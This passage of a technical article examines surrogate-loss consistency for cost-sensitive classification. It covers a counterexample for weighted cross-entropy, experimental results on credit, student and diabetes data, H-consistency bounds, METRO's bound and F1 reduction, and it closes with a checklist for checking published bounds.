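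Cost-weighted versions of smooth losses such as cross-entropy require stronger assumptions. The surrogate risk must be convex in the model's parameters, and the parameters that produce the best boundary must be its unique minimiser. The second condition nearly assumes the conclusion, and the paper acknowledges that the result relies heavily on it.

They show that the theorem fails without it. Let α = 0.3, and let η be the logistic function of x₁/x₂ at four inputs:

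| Input (x₁, x₂) | Share of population | η | Right decision | Decision of the best weighted cross-entropy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 1) | 0.45 | 0.12 | negative | negative |
| (−1, 3) | 0.05 | 0.42 | positive | negative |
| (1, 3) | 0.45 | 0.58 | positive | positive |
| (2, 1) | 0.05 | 0.88 | positive | positive |

The linear score x₁ + x₂ gives the correct decision at all four inputs. But the linear score with the lowest weighted cross-entropy is 0.677x₁ + 0.204x₂, which is negative at the second input and so gives the wrong decision there. Cross-entropy depends on how accurate the probabilities are, and these weights fit them better at two other inputs, where most of the population lies. The mistake has an excess cost of 0.05 × (0.417 − 0.3) ≈ 0.006.

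### Experiments with linear models

To see whether such differences occur in practice, Finocchiaro and colleagues trained linear models on their synthetic population and on three public datasets: German credit, student performance and diabetes. The last two have three classes, with costs between 1 and 5 for mistakes. The main experiments used 500 examples, and the researchers repeated them with larger samples. They averaged the main results over 100 random seeds, which changed the choice of examples and the model's initial weights. For post-processing, they multiplied the class scores by random weights and kept the weights that did best on validation data.

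| Dataset and sample size | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy, post-processed | Weighted cross-entropy | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 500 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.364 | 0.353 |
| Synthetic, 10,000 | 0.427 | 0.391 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
| German credit, 500 | 0.796 | 0.685 | 0.627 | 0.625 |
| German credit, 1,000 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 0.573 | 0.572 |
| Student performance, 500 | 0.785 | 0.841 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
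| Student performance, 4,424 | 0.639 | 0.624 | 0.637 | 0.584 |
| Diabetes, 500 | 0.726 | 0.741 | 0.746 | 0.716 |
| Diabetes, 253,680 | 0.673 | 0.655 | 0.660 | 0.675 |

The numbers are average costs, and the synthetic results agree with the theory. They are consistent with costs of 5 and 1, although the paper's table lists 5/6 and 1/6. With costs of 5 and 1, the lowest possible average cost is 0.300, and the embedding comes within 0.004 of it. The best vertical line has an average cost of about 0.36, so part of the shortfall of post-processed cross-entropy comes from the weight search or from training.

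On the German credit dataset, the two cost-sensitive losses do better than post-processing at both sample sizes. However, 70% of the applicants are good risks, so refusing everyone would have a cost of 0.70, which is lower than the plain cross-entropy model's. In a variant that allowed deferring any case at a cost of 0.5, the embedding's cost with 500 examples was 0.538, higher than if it had deferred every case.

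The results with three classes are less clear. With 500 examples, the standard errors for diabetes are between 0.03 and 0.04, larger than any difference in that row. With the full diabetes data, post-processed cross-entropy has the lowest cost and the embedding the highest. Finocchiaro and colleagues suspect that the smoothness of cross-entropy explains this result. With a four-layer network they also trained, the embedding was still best or close to best, but by a smaller margin.

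### Bounds that take the model class into account

An H-consistency bound compares a model with the best in its own class instead of the best measurable function. (H is the usual symbol for the class, here called F.) For a loss L, the minimizability gap introduced earlier is

g_L = inf_F R_L − E[inf over f in F of C_L(η(X), f(X))].

Let g be the corresponding gap for the cost itself. An H-consistency bound has the form

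R(f) − inf_F R + g ≤ Γ(R_L(f) − inf_F R_L + g_L)

for every f in F, where Γ is concave and nondecreasing with Γ(0) = 0. It takes the place of ψ⁻¹.

When g_L is written out, the two inf_F R_L terms on the right cancel. If the class can produce every real score at each input, as linear models with unrestricted weights can, then g_L equals the approximation error and the remaining terms equal R_L(f) − R_L∗, the ordinary excess surrogate risk. The left-hand side is likewise the ordinary excess cost, so for such a class the bound is the earlier inequality in different notation.

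The bound with the minimizability gap can improve on the ordinary bound when the class limits the size of the scores. Suppose that every input has η = 0.9, costs are equal, and the class contains only constant scores between −½ and ½. The lowest hinge risk in the class is 0.6, at a score of ½, while the lowest without the restriction is 0.2. The approximation error is 0.4, so even for the best model in the class, the ordinary bound limits the excess error rate only to 0.4. The minimizability gap is zero because one model is best at every input, but Γ becomes steeper. Zhong's formula for the hinge loss with scores limited to B, where B ≤ 1, gives Γ(u) = u/B, which is 2u here. The bound then guarantees that the best model has an excess error rate of zero, which is its actual value.

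Zhong argues that H-consistency bounds give better guarantees because only the target's approximation error appears outside Γ, whereas ordinary bounds have the surrogate's approximation error inside Γ. But that comparison uses a bound without g_L. In the general theorem, g_L is inside Γ, and for unrestricted linear scores it is as large as the surrogate approximation error it replaces.

### METRO's cost-sensitive bound

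Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification*, prove an H-consistency bound for any matrix of four nonnegative costs. The surrogate multiplies φ(−t) by the cost of predicting positive and φ(t) by the cost of predicting negative. If the margin loss φ has an H-consistency bound βu^κ for the error rate, with κ between 0 and 1, the cost-sensitive bound is

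β(2L_max)^(1−κ)·u^κ,

where L_max is the largest cost. The proof uses the weighting argument from earlier sections. At each input, the total cost weight W(x) is at most 2L_max, and Jensen's inequality extends the result to the population.

When correct decisions cost nothing, the factor 2 is unnecessary, because W(x) = (1−α)η + α(1−η) never exceeds L_max. Using the exact ν reduces the bound further. For α = 0.1 and a value of 0.01 inside Γ:

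| Loss | METRO's formula | Limit on excess cost | Limit from the exact ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, exponential | 2√(L_max·u) | 0.190 | 0.068 |
| Squared (zero for margins above 1) | √(2L_max·u) | 0.134 | 0.047 |
| Hinge | u | 0.010 | 0.010 |

Mao and colleagues require the class to be regular, meaning it can produce both decisions at every input. Regularity is not enough for the constants in the table to hold. For example, if all scores lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the class can be regular, but Zhong's formula gives a hinge bound of 10u. Finocchiaro and colleagues write that METRO's results do not apply to costs described by a single α, but Mao and colleagues name these costs as a special case.

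METRO is an algorithm for metrics that are ratios, such as F₁ = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the shares of true positives, false positives and false negatives. F₁ is at least λ exactly when 2TP − λ(2TP + FP + FN) ≥ 0. The share of positives π is fixed and TP = π − FN, so the left-hand side equals

2(1−λ)π − (2−λ)FN − λFP.

Maximising F₁ is equivalent to a cost-sensitive problem with α = λ/2, where λ is the highest F₁ that the hypothesis class can reach. Because this λ is unknown, METRO trains a model for each of several values and keeps the model with the highest F₁.

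In the experiments, a small convolutional network separated two classes from each of three image datasets. With the logistic loss, METRO's average F₁ over five runs was 0.936 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.919 for the best of four baselines and 0.900 for ordinary training. On CIFAR-100 the difference from the best baseline was 0.006, less than one standard deviation.

The results for the Jaccard measure, TP/(TP + FP + FN), are harder to interpret. Ordinary training scores about 0.47 on each dataset, which corresponds to an F₁ of 0.64, but the paper reports an F₁ of at least 0.90. The paper's printed coefficients define TP/(1 − FP) instead, which would explain the discrepancy. With balanced classes, a classifier that predicts positive for every image gets a perfect score on that measure.

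### When the gap is large

With unlimited data and perfect training, the estimation error vanishes and the guarantee is Γ(g_L) − g. For α = 0.1, the guarantee should be below 0.1 to improve on predicting positive for everyone. With METRO's formula for the logistic loss and g = 0, this requires g_L < 0.0028. With the exact ν, g_L can be up to 0.020.

The four-input example has a gap of 0.0033. For this gap, METRO's formula bounds the excess cost by 0.096, and the exact ν bounds it by about 0.054. The actual excess cost is 0.006. Predicting positive for every input has an excess cost of 0.081, so METRO's bound doesn't guarantee that the best weighted cross-entropy model beats this trivial rule.

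Zhong describes the gap as a property of the class and the population that "we cannot hope to estimate or minimize". A partial test is still possible when the class can produce every score. If a larger model's surrogate risk on fresh data is 0.03 lower, the smaller class has a gap of at least about 0.03, which is too large for a useful guarantee with the logistic loss. The test is only partial because failing to find a better model does not show that the gap is small.

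Mao and colleagues expect small gaps for neural networks on nearly separable data. The older upper-bound argument gives a tighter limit on such data. It divides the weighted logistic risk by ln 2, so a surrogate risk of 0.01 limits the cost to 0.0144, compared with 0.068 from the calibration function.

### A checklist for published bounds

1. Check that the loss, with the class weights and cut-off actually used, is calibrated for α.
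2. Find the units. The scale of the costs, the weights in the loss and the base of the logarithm must match those in the theorem.
3. See whether the constant depends on the maximum of the total cost weight W(x) or on its average.
4. Look for the step from single inputs to the population, and check that it uses ψ if ν is not convex.
5. Check that the exponent applies at the model's actual excess risk, and look for the evidence behind any low-noise exponent.
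6. Find the approximation error. It may appear as a minimizability gap or be hidden in an assumption that the class contains the best score function. Ask whether such a function exists for the loss in question.
7. Insert numbers and compare the result with the smaller of α and 1−α, which a constant prediction guarantees.
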